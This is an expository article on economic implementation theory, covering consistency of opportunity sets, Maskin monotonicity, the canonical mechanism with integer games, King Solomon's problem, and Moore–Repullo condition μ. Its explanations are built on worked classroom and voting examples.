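# Consistency conditions in implementation theory: what a deviating player can obtain, from Maskin monotonicity to conditions on solution concepts

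## Social choice rules, mechanisms and what a deviating player can obtain

Implementation theory in economics studies which collective goals a group can reach through a set of rules when whoever writes the rules does not know what its members want. A government choosing public goods is in this position, since the best choice depends on how much citizens value them. So is an auctioneer who wants the goods to go to the bidders who value them most. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) described the wider field as the "engineering" side of economics because a designer starts with a goal and looks for an institution that reaches it, whereas most theorists start with an institution and predict its outcomes.

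The players themselves can design the mechanism. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, gives the example of a home owner and a contractor who both know how a renovation went, including how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but no court could verify it. They can still sign a contract that makes the outcome depend on what each of them later does, so that the court only has to enforce the contract.

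Simply asking people what they know tends to fail. In Maskin's example, an energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. It wants oil in one state of the world and gas in the other, and only Alice and Bob know which state holds. Suppose it asks them, and flips a coin between oil and gas if their answers differ. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so Alice always reports the gas state and Bob always reports the oil state. The authority therefore flips a coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time.

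### States, rules and mechanisms

A *state* θ specifies everyone's preferences over a set A of possible outcomes. Unless otherwise noted, the players know the state and the designer does not. A *social choice rule* F maps each state θ to the set F(θ) of outcomes desired in that state; if it always selects exactly one outcome, it is a *social choice function*. A *mechanism*, or game form, consists of a set of strategies for each player and a function g that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. The designer cannot tell the states apart, so must use the same mechanism in all of them.

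A small example from Altun, Barlo and Dalkıran (2022), in *Implementation with a Sympathizer*, shows all of these at once. Three students, Ann, Bob and Charlie, are to take a course from a visiting professor, who can teach topic x, y, z or t. The professor wants to teach x if the class is enthusiastic (state θ₁) and t if it is not (state θ₂). One pair of rankings that fits the example, best topic first, is this:

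| State | Ann | Bob | Charlie | Rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | x, y, z, t | z, x, t, y | t, y, x, z | x |
| θ₂ | t, x, z, y | x, t, y, z | y, t, z, x | t |

In the mechanism, Ann chooses U or D, Bob chooses L or R, and Charlie chooses W or E, all at the same time. The table below gives the topic that each of the eight combinations produces. Its last two columns list the students who could get a topic they prefer by changing only their own choice.

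| Ann, Bob, Charlie | Outcome | Gains by deviating in θ₁ | Gains by deviating in θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, L, W | x | nobody | Charlie |
| U, R, W | y | Bob | Ann, Bob |
| D, L, W | y | Ann, Bob | Ann |
| D, R, W | z | Ann, Charlie | Bob, Charlie |
| U, L, E | z | Ann, Charlie | Bob |
| U, R, E | y | Bob | Ann |
| D, L, E | y | Bob | Ann, Bob |
| D, R, E | t | Ann | nobody |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Here each state has exactly one Nash equilibrium. In θ₁ it is (U, L, W), with outcome x, and in θ₂ it is (D, R, E), with outcome t. The professor therefore gets the right topic in both states without learning the mood of the class.

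### The inclusion test

Write s for a combination of strategies (a *strategy profile*), sᵢ for player i's part of it and s₋ᵢ for everyone else's. Player i's *opportunity set* at s contains every outcome that i can bring about while the others stay put:

Oᵢ(s) = {g(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) : sᵢ′ is any strategy of player i}.

This set always contains the outcome g(s), since i can choose not to deviate. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, call it the attainable set. Player i's *lower contour set* at outcome a in state θ, written Lᵢ(a, θ), contains every outcome that i likes no better than a in that state, including a and any outcome i finds equally good.

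Now take a profile s with outcome a. It is a Nash equilibrium in θ if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ′, player i likes g(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) no better than a. As sᵢ′ runs through all of i's strategies, the outcomes g(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) run through exactly the set Oᵢ(s). And to like an outcome no better than a is just what it means for that outcome to lie in Lᵢ(a, θ). So s is a Nash equilibrium in θ if and only if

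Oᵢ(s) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ) for every player i.

The inclusion restates the definition of Nash equilibrium with the mechanism on the left and preferences on the right, so only the right side changes with the state. At (U, L, W) Ann and Bob can each get x or y, and Charlie can get x or z. In θ₁ the lower contour sets at x are {x, y, z, t} for Ann, {x, y, t} for Bob and {x, z} for Charlie, so all three inclusions hold, Charlie's with equality. In θ₂ Charlie ranks x last, so Charlie's lower contour set at x shrinks to {x}. Charlie can still get topic z, which is now outside that set, so (U, L, W) is no longer an equilibrium.

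### Full and partial implementation

A *solution concept*, such as Nash equilibrium, specifies which strategy profiles to expect in every game. A mechanism *fully implements* a rule F under a given solution concept if, in every state θ, it has a solution and the outcomes of its solutions are exactly the set F(θ). Barlo and Dalkıran (2020), in *Behavioral Implementation under Incomplete Information*, describe *partial implementation* as requiring only that some equilibrium deliver what the rule selects, even if other equilibria do not. Maskin and Sjostrom define *weak implementation*, where the rule must select every equilibrium outcome, but some outcomes it selects may never occur in equilibrium. For a rule that selects a single outcome in each state, weak and full implementation are the same.

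With three players who all know the state, partial implementation of a single-valued rule is very easy. In the mechanism Maskin and Sjostrom describe, all players report the state, and the mechanism implements what the rule selects for the state that at least two of them report. In the classroom example, this is a majority vote on the mood of the class. If all three students tell the truth, none of them can change the outcome by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for all three to announce θ₁ when the true state is θ₂. Every student's opportunity set is then {x}, where x is the outcome the rule selects for θ₁, and {x} lies inside every lower contour set at x in every state. The professor may therefore teach x when it doesn't suit the true mood of the class.

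A dishonest equilibrium can matter even when the mechanism also has an honest one, because the players may all prefer the dishonest one. This was the main reason Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, doubted the view that people will naturally settle on the honest equilibrium. In their example, a manager wants a team of employees to work hard, but the incentive scheme has a second equilibrium in which everyone shirks. If all the employees prefer shirking, it is reasonable to expect them to choose that equilibrium. The objection is strongest where the designer's interests diverge from the players', which is also where the designer most needs a mechanism.

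### Consistency of opportunity sets

Suppose a mechanism fully implements F in Nash equilibrium. For each state θ and each outcome a in F(θ) there must be an equilibrium that produces a. Choose one, and write Xᵢ(a, θ) for player i's opportunity set at it. These sets have two properties, which together make up *consistency*:

1. If the rule selects a in θ, then a belongs to Xᵢ(a, θ) and is best there for every player i in state θ. In symbols, a ∈ Xᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ).
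2. If the rule selects a in θ but not in another state θ′, then for at least one player j, a is no longer best in Xⱼ(a, θ) when the state is θ′. In symbols, Xⱼ(a, θ) ⊄ Lⱼ(a, θ′).

Part 1 restates the inclusion test. If part 2 failed for some a, θ and θ′, everyone's opportunity set would also lie inside their lower contour set for θ′, so by the inclusion test the strategies that produce a in θ would also be an equilibrium in θ′. Their outcome would still be a, which the rule does not select in θ′, contradicting full implementation. *Implementation with Missing Data* (Barlo and Dalkıran, 2023) gives essentially this argument for a setting where the designer has only incomplete data on preferences. The name "consistency" comes from Geoffroy de Clippel. His working paper *Behavioral Implementation* (2012) states the condition for single-valued rules as "Property M", as part of a theorem about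 people whose choices follow no fixed ranking. If players have fixed rankings, sets with both properties exist exactly when the rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity, the best-known condition in the field.

Only the proof of part 2 uses the absence of bad equilibria, which is why part 2 separates full from partial implementation. Part 1 holds if every player is given the one-member set {a}, and the majority vote on the mood of the class does this. Part 2 rules this out whenever the rule depends on the state, because some player must then be able to obtain an outcome other than a by deviating, but must not prefer that outcome to a in θ.

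Together, the two parts imply a *preference reversal*. By part 2, player j's opportunity set contains an outcome b that j strictly prefers to a in θ′. By part 1, j likes b no better than a in θ. Besides having this reversal, j must be able to obtain b alone. In the classroom, Charlie provides the reversal for x, ranking x above z in θ₁ and z above x in θ₂. Ann provides it for t, since at (D, R, E) she can switch the outcome to y, which she ranks below t in θ₂ and above t in θ₁.

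The condition does not depend on which player objects. Altun and colleagues give a second pair of rankings for which the same mechanism works, in which Bob abandons x in θ₂ and Charlie abandons t in θ₁. They also count the combinations of strict rankings across the two states that are consistent with these six opportunity sets. In each state, 12³ = 1,728 ranking profiles satisfy part 1, and 8³ = 512 of those fail part 2. This leaves 1,216 profiles per state, or 1,216² = 1,478,656 combinations out of about 191 million.

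However, the mechanism does not work for all of them. If Bob's ranking in θ₁ changes to x, y, t, z and everything else stays the same, the six sets are still consistent, because Ann still deviates from t in θ₁ and Charlie still deviates from x in θ₂. But (D, L, E) is now an equilibrium in θ₁, and its outcome is y, which the rule never selects. Ann could only change the outcome to z and Bob only to t, which they like less than y, and Charlie cannot change it. Consistency concerns only the strategy profiles that are supposed to be played, so a designer has to deal with other equilibria by other means.

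### When players move in turn

So far the students have chosen simultaneously. Suppose instead that Ann moves first, then Bob, then Charlie, and each sees the earlier moves. The eight outcomes stay the same. A strategy is now a complete plan, so Bob's must specify a move after U and a move after D, and Charlie's must specify a move in each of four situations.

A *subgame* is the part of a game that remains from a point where every player knows everything that has happened so far. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Where players move one at a time and the game has a last move, *backward induction* finds such an equilibrium by working out what the last player would do in each situation, treating that as settled, and then doing the same for the player before.

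In θ₂, Charlie chooses z over x after U and L, and t over z after D and R. In the other two situations the outcome is y whatever Charlie does. Bob can foresee this. After U he can get z or y, and he plays R to get y. After D he can get y or t, and he plays R to get t. Ann therefore gets y if she plays U and t if she plays D, so she plays D. The outcome is t, as the rule requires. The same steps in θ₁ lead to x.

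The version with turns also has an unwanted Nash equilibrium in θ₂ that the simultaneous version did not have. Suppose Bob plans to play R after U and L after D, and Charlie's plan is unchanged. Ann then gets y whether she plays U or D, so she may as well play U, and neither Bob nor Charlie can do better once she has. The outcome is y. The equilibrium depends on Bob's plan to answer D with L, but if Ann played D, he would do better with R, which would give him t. Moore and Repullo call such a threat incredible, and subgame perfection removes it.

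We can also detect the flaw by applying the inclusion test to the subgame that begins after D. At the start of the game, the opportunity sets are {y} for Ann, {y, z} for Bob and {y} for Charlie, and each lies inside that player's lower contour set at y in θ₂. In the subgame after D, Bob's plan yields y and his opportunity set is {y, t}, but t lies outside his lower contour set {y, z}. A profile is subgame perfect in a state exactly when it passes the inclusion test in every subgame, with lower contour sets taken at the outcome the profile would produce from the start of that subgame.

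### Names with more than one meaning

"Consistency" has other meanings in game theory. Under Bezalel Peleg and Stef Tijs's reduced-game principle, a profile that solves a game must also solve the smaller game left when some players' strategies are fixed as the profile specifies. In *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, Brandl and Brandt (2023) use the word for an axiom requiring a profile that solves two games to also solve the game in which a coin toss decides which of the two is played. Unlike the condition above, both of these link the solutions of one game to those of another and do not involve a social choice rule or its outcomes. *Solution consistency*, the subject of *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023), differs from all of these because it is a property of the theory of play itself.

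"The Moore–Repullo condition" is also ambiguous. It can refer to their 1988 work on mechanisms with several stages, which gave necessary conditions and separate sufficient conditions for subgame perfect implementation. Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, later gave a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for three or more players. The term can also refer to Condition μ, from Moore and Repullo's *Nash Implementation* (1990), which is necessary and sufficient for Nash implementation with three or more players. The same paper gives another such condition for two players. Condition μ requires the existence of a family of sets with certain properties. As *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) points out, the opportunity sets of any mechanism that implements the rule in Nash equilibrium have these properties.

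## Maskin monotonicity, 1977 to 1999

Eric Maskin looked for the condition that distinguishes implementable social choice rules while he was a postdoctoral researcher with Frank Hahn in Cambridge. According to Corona Ramon (2016), finding it took him most of a year, and the economist Karl Vind then suggested a simpler version of his complicated formula. Maskin wrote up the result at MIT and circulated it as a working paper in 1977. Palfrey (1995), in *Implementation Theory*, called it a "classic (unpublished) paper". Other economists had built on it for two decades by the time a journal published it as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999).

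### The condition and why it is necessary

A social choice rule F is *Maskin monotonic* if, for every pair of states θ and θ′ and every outcome a in F(θ),

Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every player i implies a ∈ F(θ′).

If the rule selects a in θ, and every outcome that a player liked no better than a in θ is still no better than a for that player in θ′, then the rule must also select a in θ′. This holds even if some players now rank a higher or order the other outcomes differently.

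If some mechanism fully implements a rule in Nash equilibrium, consistency implies that the rule has this property. Let a be an outcome in F(θ), and let θ′ be a state for which all the inclusions above hold.

1. By part 1 of consistency, Xᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ) for every player i.
2. By assumption, Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′), so Xᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every player i. The equilibrium that produces a in θ therefore survives in θ′.
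3. If the rule did not select a in θ′, part 2 would require Xⱼ(a, θ) ⊄ Lⱼ(a, θ′) for some player j, which contradicts line 2. Hence a ∈ F(θ′).

The proof holds for any number of players and any mechanism, however ingenious.

Monotonicity also guarantees that consistent opportunity sets exist. If we make each player's set as large as part 1 of consistency allows, so that Xᵢ(a, θ) = Lᵢ(a, θ), then part 2 requires that, whenever the rule selects a in θ but not in θ′, some player j has Lⱼ(a, θ) ⊄ Lⱼ(a, θ′). This is the contrapositive of monotonicity. We can therefore check a rule without considering mechanisms. Wherever the rule drops a, we look for a preference reversal that puts some outcome b above a for one of the players. Palfrey calls this player the test agent and b the test alternative. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls the player a "whistle-blower".

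### King Solomon's problem

Two women, Anne and Bess, both claim to be the mother of a child. They know who the mother is, but King Solomon does not. He can give the child to Anne (outcome a), give it to Bess (b), or have it cut in half (c). Each woman's first choice is to get the child herself. The true mother's second choice is for the other woman to have it, while the impostor's is for it to be cut in half.

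| State | Anne's ranking | Bess's ranking | Rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ: Anne is the mother | a, b, c | b, c, a | a |
| θ′: Bess is the mother | a, c, b | b, a, c | b |

Anne ranks outcome a top in both θ and θ′, so her lower contour set at a is {a, b, c} in both states. Bess ranks a last in θ and second in θ′, so her lower contour set at a grows from {a} to {a, c}. Neither set loses a member when the state changes from θ to θ′, so monotonicity would require Solomon's rule, which selects a in θ, to select a in θ′ as well, giving the child to the impostor. But the rule selects only b in θ′, so it is not monotonic, and no mechanism fully implements it in Nash equilibrium.

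The women's preferences change between the states, but neither woman ranks a lower against any alternative when Bess is the mother. Anne reverses only b and c, and Bess moves a above c. When Bess is the mother, the only outcome she prefers to a is getting the child herself, and she also prefers that when she is lying. So a mechanism that let her object successfully to a as the mother would let her do the same as the impostor.

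With only these three outcomes, even partial implementation is impossible. Suppose a mechanism had an equilibrium s with outcome a in θ and an equilibrium t with outcome b in θ′, and suppose Anne plays her part of s while Bess plays her part of t. Bess can reach this strategy profile by deviating from s, and in θ she prefers any other outcome to a, so the profile must lead to a. Anne can reach the same profile by deviating from t, and in θ′ she prefers any other outcome to b, so it must also lead to b, a contradiction.

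Glazer and Ma's 1989 version adds a fourth outcome, in which both women and the child die. Everybody ranks it last in both states. As Palfrey points out, honesty can then be an equilibrium, since the king can threaten this outcome if the women's reports disagree. The rule is still not monotonic, however. When the state changes, Bess's lower contour set at a grows from two outcomes to three, so monotonicity still requires the rule to choose a in the new state, and it does not.

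In the Bible, Solomon does find the mother, who gives up her claim when he threatens to cut the child in half. Serrano complains that the king cheated by changing the mechanism while the women were playing it. Had the other woman known that giving up her claim would win her the child, she would probably have done the same. A legitimate solution is to assume something different about how people play. Perry and Reny, in *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, give a mechanism that awards an object at no cost to whoever values it most, provided that players successively rule out weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

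### The canonical mechanism

The second half of Maskin's theorem is a partial converse. If there are at least three players and F is monotonic and satisfies *no veto power*, some mechanism fully implements F in Nash equilibrium. No veto power means that F selects any outcome that all players, or all but one, rank top.

The proof constructs a single mechanism that works for every such rule. In Rafael Repullo's version, which Serrano presents, each player simultaneously announces an outcome, a state and a non-negative integer. Three rules determine the result:

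- Agreement rule: if everyone announces the same outcome a, the same state θ and the integer 0, and F selects a in θ, then the outcome is a.
- Single-dissenter rule: if everyone except player j makes such an announcement (a, θ, 0), and j announces something else that includes the outcome b, then the outcome is b if b lies in Lⱼ(a, θ). Otherwise it is a.
- Integer rule: in all other cases, the player who announced the highest integer gets the outcome they announced. If several players tie, the one with the lowest index wins.

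Suppose everyone announces (a, θ, 0). If player j alone deviates, the single-dissenter rule applies. Player j can get any outcome in Lⱼ(a, θ) by naming it, and naming anything else leaves a in place. So j's opportunity set is exactly Lⱼ(a, θ), where θ is the state the others announced, which need not be the true one. Player j can therefore obtain only outcomes that j would not prefer to a if θ were the true state.

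The designer could give player j a different opportunity set by replacing Lⱼ(a, θ) in the single-dissenter rule with any set Xⱼ(a, θ) that contains a. Maskin uses the largest set in which a is still best for j in θ, which gives players as many chances as possible to object to a false report.

In the classroom example, no student could correct a unanimous false report alone under a majority vote. Suppose the students use the canonical mechanism instead, and all announce (x, θ₁, 0) when the true state is θ₂. Charlie's opportunity set is {x, z}, and in θ₂ he prefers z to x, so he names z and gets it. If he named y, his favourite in θ₂, he would still get x, because in θ₁ he ranks y above x. Ann ranks x top in θ₁, so her opportunity set contains all four topics, and she can get t, her favourite in θ₂. In the smaller mechanism of the original example, her only alternative to x was y, which she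 did not want.

### Where each assumption enters the proof

Let θ* be the true state. Every outcome a in F(θ*) is an equilibrium outcome, because if everyone announces (a, θ*, 0), player j's opportunity set is Lⱼ(a, θ*) and the inclusion test holds with equality. This step does not use monotonicity or the no-veto-power condition.

The harder task is to show that the mechanism has no unwanted equilibria. Consider first an equilibrium under the agreement rule, where everyone announces (a, θ, 0) and θ may differ from the true state θ*. Player j's opportunity set is Lⱼ(a, θ), so by the inclusion test Lⱼ(a, θ) ⊆ Lⱼ(a, θ*) for every j. Monotonicity then gives a ∈ F(θ*), so the outcome is one that the social choice rule selects in the true state.

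If the equilibrium falls under the single-dissenter rule, any player other than the dissenter can break up the remaining agreement by announcing a large integer. The integer rule then applies, and the player with the largest integer can obtain any outcome. Since none of these players wants to deviate, they must all rank the current outcome top. The dissenter can obtain only outcomes in Lⱼ(a, θ) and may prefer another outcome, but F still selects the current one by no veto power, because all the other players rank it top.

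In an equilibrium under the integer rule, any player can obtain any outcome by naming a higher integer. The equilibrium outcome must therefore be everyone's favourite, so the no-veto-power condition covers this case too.

No veto power thus covers the strategy profiles that consistency does not restrict. In the smaller classroom mechanism, changing Bob's ranking in θ₁ to x, y, t, z created an unwanted equilibrium. The canonical mechanism avoids this problem. Any equilibrium outside the agreement rule must result in a topic that at least two students rank first. In θ₁ the only such topic is x, which the professor wants to teach anyway, and in θ₂ no topic qualifies.

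The no-veto-power condition holds trivially in many economic settings. If three or more people are dividing goods and each always wants more, no two of them have the same favourite division, so the condition never requires a particular division to be selected.

The proof also shows why two players are not enough. If one announces (a, θ, 0) and the other (a′, θ′, 0), either could be the dissenter, and the mechanism gives no way to tell which.

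Maskin stated this half of the theorem in 1977 without a complete proof. Maskin and Sjostrom credit Williams (1986), Repullo (1987) and Saijo (1988) with rigorous proofs, and Palfrey also credits McKelvey (1989). Saijo and McKelvey also simplified the messages players send. Saijo showed that each player need only report their own preferences and those of one neighbour, rather than everyone's. In McKelvey's version, players announce lower contour sets directly.

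### The trouble with integer games

Two players with different favourite outcomes cannot both be satisfied under the integer rule. The loser wants to name a higher integer than the winner, who then wants to name a higher one still, and this never ends because there is no highest integer. The proof depends on this endless contest to show that unwanted profiles are not equilibria. Critics find it an unconvincing reason to expect that people will not end up at those profiles. If players did enter such a contest, Nash equilibrium would not predict what they would do.

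Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, called such constructions "tail-chasing". He showed that if a designer may use any mechanism and preferences satisfy a basic condition, every social choice rule can be implemented assuming only that players avoid dominated strategies. It is hard to believe that such a weak assumption about behaviour could make every social goal attainable. Jackson traced the result to mechanisms with questionable features, including a reward for announcing the highest integer.

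One response is to make the number of messages finite. Maskin and Sjostrom use a *modulo game*, in which each of the n players names an integer from 1 to n, and the remainder when the sum is divided by n determines whose announced outcome is chosen. Whatever the others name, a player can name a number that gets their own outcome chosen. A best reply therefore always exists, but players with different favourite outcomes still cannot all be satisfied.

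Unfortunately, the finite version allows unwanted equilibria in which players choose at random. In the classroom in state θ₂, suppose each student names their favourite topic and a state in which the professor would not teach it, and picks a number from 1 to 3 with equal probability. Then each has a one-in-three chance of deciding the topic, whichever numbers the other two pick, and nobody can gain by changing their announcement. The class gets t, x or y with equal probability, although the professor wants t. This does not contradict Maskin's theorem, which in its usual form covers only strategies without randomisation. Later authors built finite mechanisms that avoid both devices under additional assumptions.

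Defenders of integer games mostly say that nobody is supposed to play them. Serrano regards them as "just a method of proof" for finding out which rules are implementable, and expects more realistic mechanisms in any particular application. Palfrey says they are strange because one mechanism has to work for every implementable rule in every setting, so it cannot use special features of, say, auctions or public goods. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) places the theorem in "Bohr's Quadrant", a label for basic research pursued for understanding rather than for use.

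This is a good answer to the complaint that integer games are impractical. It is less convincing to someone who doubts that Nash equilibrium is the right theory of play in such a game, because the existence proof depends on that theory. But the doubt affects only the sufficiency proof. The proof that monotonicity is necessary uses no integer game, so the negative results still hold.

Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, defends Nash equilibrium on more general grounds. He admits that games often have several equilibria and that even rational players may guess wrongly about one another, but argues that these problems are milder when someone has designed the game. The players know the rules because the designer told them, whereas carmakers competing with each other can hardly be sure what moves are available or what payoffs they would lead to. The designer can also choose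 a game with a single equilibrium. This argument supports the assumption that players know the mechanism, but it does not address whether they also know each other's preferences, as Maskin's theorem requires.

### Which familiar rules are monotonic?

Kartik, Tercieux and Holden describe monotonicity as "fairly demanding", and several voting rules fail it. Let seven voters choose among a, b and c by plurality, so that the candidate with the most first places wins. Three voters rank them a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, b, a. Candidate a wins with three first places. Now let the last two voters swap b and c. Candidate b then wins with four first places, although no voter has changed how they rank a against b or c. Plurality is therefore not monotonic. The Borda rule, which gives candidates points according to their place in each ranking, and the Copeland rule, which counts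 victories in pairwise contests, are not monotonic either. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, with three or more candidates these rules cannot even be weakly implemented in Nash equilibrium. With two candidates and an odd number of voters who are never indifferent, majority rule satisfies both of Maskin's conditions.

Rules that add up people's utilities fail monotonicity for a different reason. If intensities of preference change but rankings do not, all lower contour sets stay the same, so a monotonic rule must select the same outcomes, but a utilitarian rule may select different ones.

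Much of the difficulty comes from requiring a single outcome. If voters may have any strict ranking of a finite set of candidates, and a monotonic social choice function selects each of at least three candidates in some state, then one voter is a dictator. If voters may also be indifferent, the function must be constant. Suppose it selected a in one state and a different outcome a′ in another. In a state where everyone ranks a and a′ jointly at the top, neither has fallen in anyone's ranking, so monotonicity would require the function to select both.

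Monotonicity is less restrictive for rules that can select several outcomes. The weak Pareto rule, which selects every outcome a unless everyone strictly prefers some alternative, is monotonic. Suppose it selects a in θ, and no player's lower contour set at a loses a member in θ′. If everyone strictly preferred some b to a in θ′, then b would lie outside every player's lower contour set in θ′, and therefore also in θ. Everyone would then have strictly preferred b to a in θ, and the rule would not have selected a. The weak Pareto rule also satisfies no veto power, so it is implementable with three or more players. The stricter Pareto rule, which rejects a if some alternative is better for one person and worse for nobody, is not monotonic when players can be indifferent.

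The most important economic example is the Walrasian rule, which selects the allocations that competitive markets would produce. Serrano considers two consumers and two goods. The first consumer starts with 3 units of one good and 9 of the other, and the second with 9 and 3. In θ each consumer's utility is the product xy of the quantities consumed, and trade leaves both with (6, 6). In θ′ the second consumer's utility is x²y instead, and the market no longer produces (6, 6). Monotonicity therefore requires a preference reversal. The second consumer has one between (6, 6) and (7, 5), because (7, 5) gives less utility in θ (35 against 36) but more in θ′ (245 against 216).

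Palfrey explains why this works more generally. When each consumer has some of every good, the indifference curve through their competitive bundle is tangent to their budget line. If a change in preferences ends the equilibrium, some consumer's new indifference curve through the same bundle must cross the budget line, and therefore the old curve. Because the two curves cross, that consumer ranks some bundles differently in the two states.

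The argument can break down if someone consumes none of a good. A consumer may be able to afford bundles larger than the economy's total supply, and a change in how they rank those bundles can stop an allocation from being a competitive equilibrium, even if no ranking of feasible outcomes changes. The usual fix is to let consumers choose only bundles that the economy could supply. This gives the constrained Walrasian rule, the smallest monotonic rule that contains the original.

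The results are more restrictive with two players. If all strict rankings are possible, every weakly efficient rule that is Nash implementable is a dictatorship. Maskin and Sjostrom prove this using opportunity sets. For each outcome a, one of the players must be able to obtain a whatever the other does. Otherwise there is a strategy profile from which neither can reach a, and it would be an inefficient equilibrium if both ranked a first and the profile's outcome second. The same player must have this power over every outcome, because there would be no equilibrium if each player could obtain a different favourite whatever the other did. The results are also negative for bargaining, a natural two-player application. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) cites a proof by Vartiainen that no efficient and symmetric bargaining solution is Nash implementable, and shows that the compromise rule it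 proposes is not monotonic.

### Rules that violate no veto power

Monotonicity and no veto power are together sufficient for implementation, but no veto power is not necessary. For example, the rule that selects every outcome all players like at least as much as a fixed status quo is monotonic and, with three or more players, implementable. It violates no veto power because it does not select an outcome that every player but one likes best if the remaining player would be worse off than under the status quo.

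*The Implementability of Liberalism* (2025) gives another example, with a mechanism simple enough to use. Each of three players has their own pair of outcomes, six outcomes in all, and the rule selects from each pair the outcome its owner prefers. In the mechanism, each player names a player and an outcome from their own pair. If at least two of them name the same player, that player's outcome results, and otherwise player 1's does. When all three name the same player, that player's opportunity set is their own pair, and the others' opportunity sets contain only the current outcome. No equilibrium can produce an outcome the rule does not select, because the player whose outcome results can always switch to the other one in their pair. Yet the rule can fail to select an outcome that two players rank first, since it may belong to the third player's pair and the third may prefer the other outcome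 in that pair.

Monotonicity alone is not sufficient either, as Maskin showed with a counterexample, and the exact requirement for three or more players is Condition μ.

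## The exact condition for Nash implementation, 1990 to 1992

The canonical mechanism can have unwanted equilibria if a rule is monotonic but violates no veto power. Maskin and Sjostrom give an example, originally from Maskin, in which three voters have strict rankings of a, b and c. The rule selects the majority's choice between a and b. It also selects c, but only if all three voters rank c first. This rule is monotonic, but it violates no veto power because it does not select c when only two voters rank c first.

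Let voter 1 rank b, a, c in state θ, while the other two prefer a to b. The rule selects a. If everyone announces (a, θ, 0) in the canonical mechanism, voter 1's opportunity set is {a, c}, the whole lower contour set. Now suppose the true state is θ′, in which voter 1 ranks b, c, a and the other two rank c first. If the other two still announce (a, θ, 0), voter 1 does best by asking for c. The others then have their favourite outcome, so nobody wants to deviate. Outcome c is therefore an equilibrium outcome in θ′, but the rule does not select it because voter 1 ranks b first.

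We can repair the mechanism by removing c from voter 1's opportunity set, leaving {a}. This does no harm, because the rule drops a only when a majority has come to prefer b. One of the other two voters must then have switched from a to b, and that voter can object by naming b. The rule is therefore implementable. In general, opportunity sets must be large enough to let someone object to a wrong outcome, but not so large that objections create new equilibria.

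### Condition μ

Moore and Repullo combined these two requirements in 1990. A rule F satisfies *condition μ* if there is a set B of outcomes, containing every outcome that F selects in any state, and if for every player i, state θ and outcome a in F(θ) there is a set Cᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ B with the following properties. The set contains a, and a is best in it for player i in θ. In addition, for every state θ′:

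- (i) If every player i finds a best in Cᵢ(a, θ) in θ′, then F selects a in θ′.
- (ii) If some player i finds c best in Cᵢ(a, θ) in θ′, and every other player finds c best in B, then F selects c in θ′.
- (iii) If every player finds d best in B in θ′, then F selects d in θ′.

With three or more players, a rule is Nash implementable if and only if it satisfies condition μ.

To see why the condition is necessary, take any mechanism that implements F. Let B be the set of all outcomes the mechanism can produce, and let Cᵢ(a, θ) be player i's opportunity set at an equilibrium that produces a in θ. Part (i) and the requirement that a be best in Cᵢ(a, θ) together amount to consistency, which rules out this equilibrium in any state where F does not select a.

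Part (ii) concerns what happens after a deviation. Since c belongs to player i's opportunity set, i has a strategy that produces c while the others keep their strategies unchanged. In θ′, player i can then do no better, because i's opportunity set is still Cᵢ(a, θ). The others can do no better either, whatever outcomes they can reach, because c is their favourite outcome in B. The deviation therefore leads to an equilibrium, so F has to select c. In Maskin's voting example, part (ii) fails if voter 1 can obtain c.

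Part (iii) covers every other way of producing an outcome. If d is everyone's favourite in B, any strategy profile that produces d is an equilibrium.

The set B matters because a designer may have to exclude some outcomes altogether. For example, a mechanism that produces c whatever the players do implements the rule that always selects c. If the mechanism could also produce d, there would be an unwanted equilibrium in any state where everyone ranks d first. The constant rule satisfies condition μ with B = {c}, although it usually violates no veto power.

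To prove sufficiency, we only need to adjust the canonical mechanism so that players announce outcomes in B and a single dissenter j can obtain the outcomes in Cⱼ(a, θ) instead of those in Lⱼ(a, θ).

Truthful agreement on a selected outcome a is still an equilibrium, since a is best for each player in that player's set. For the other equilibria, part (i) replaces monotonicity under the agreement rule, part (ii) replaces no veto power when there is a single dissenter, and part (iii) replaces no veto power under the integer rule.

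Maskin's sufficiency theorem is a special case. If F is monotonic and satisfies no veto power, all three parts hold when B contains every outcome and Cᵢ(a, θ) = Lᵢ(a, θ).

The full lower contour sets also satisfy condition μ for the status quo rule, even though the rule violates the no veto power condition. The status quo lies in every player's lower contour set at a selected outcome. If player i finds c best in such a set in θ′, and all the others rank c top, then every player likes c at least as much as the status quo, so the rule selects c.

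### When there are only two players

The canonical mechanism needs a third player to identify the dissenter. With only two, a single outcome must somehow discourage both possible deviations.

Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium that produces a in θ and another that produces a′ in θ′. Let player 1 play their part of the first equilibrium while player 2 plays theirs of the second, and call the resulting outcome w. Player 2 could have produced w by deviating from the first equilibrium, so w belongs to C₂(a, θ). Player 1 could have produced it by deviating from the second, so w also belongs to C₁(a′, θ′). Condition μ2, the two-player version of condition μ, therefore adds a fourth part:

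- (iv) For every a in F(θ) and a′ in F(θ′), some outcome w belongs to both C₂(a, θ) and C₁(a′, θ′). Moreover, F selects w in every state where player 2 finds w best in C₂(a, θ) and player 1 finds w best in C₁(a′, θ′).

The second sentence is necessary because the mixed strategy profile would be an equilibrium in such a state. Dutta and Sen (1991) independently reached the same characterisation in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Two-Person Nash Implementation*.

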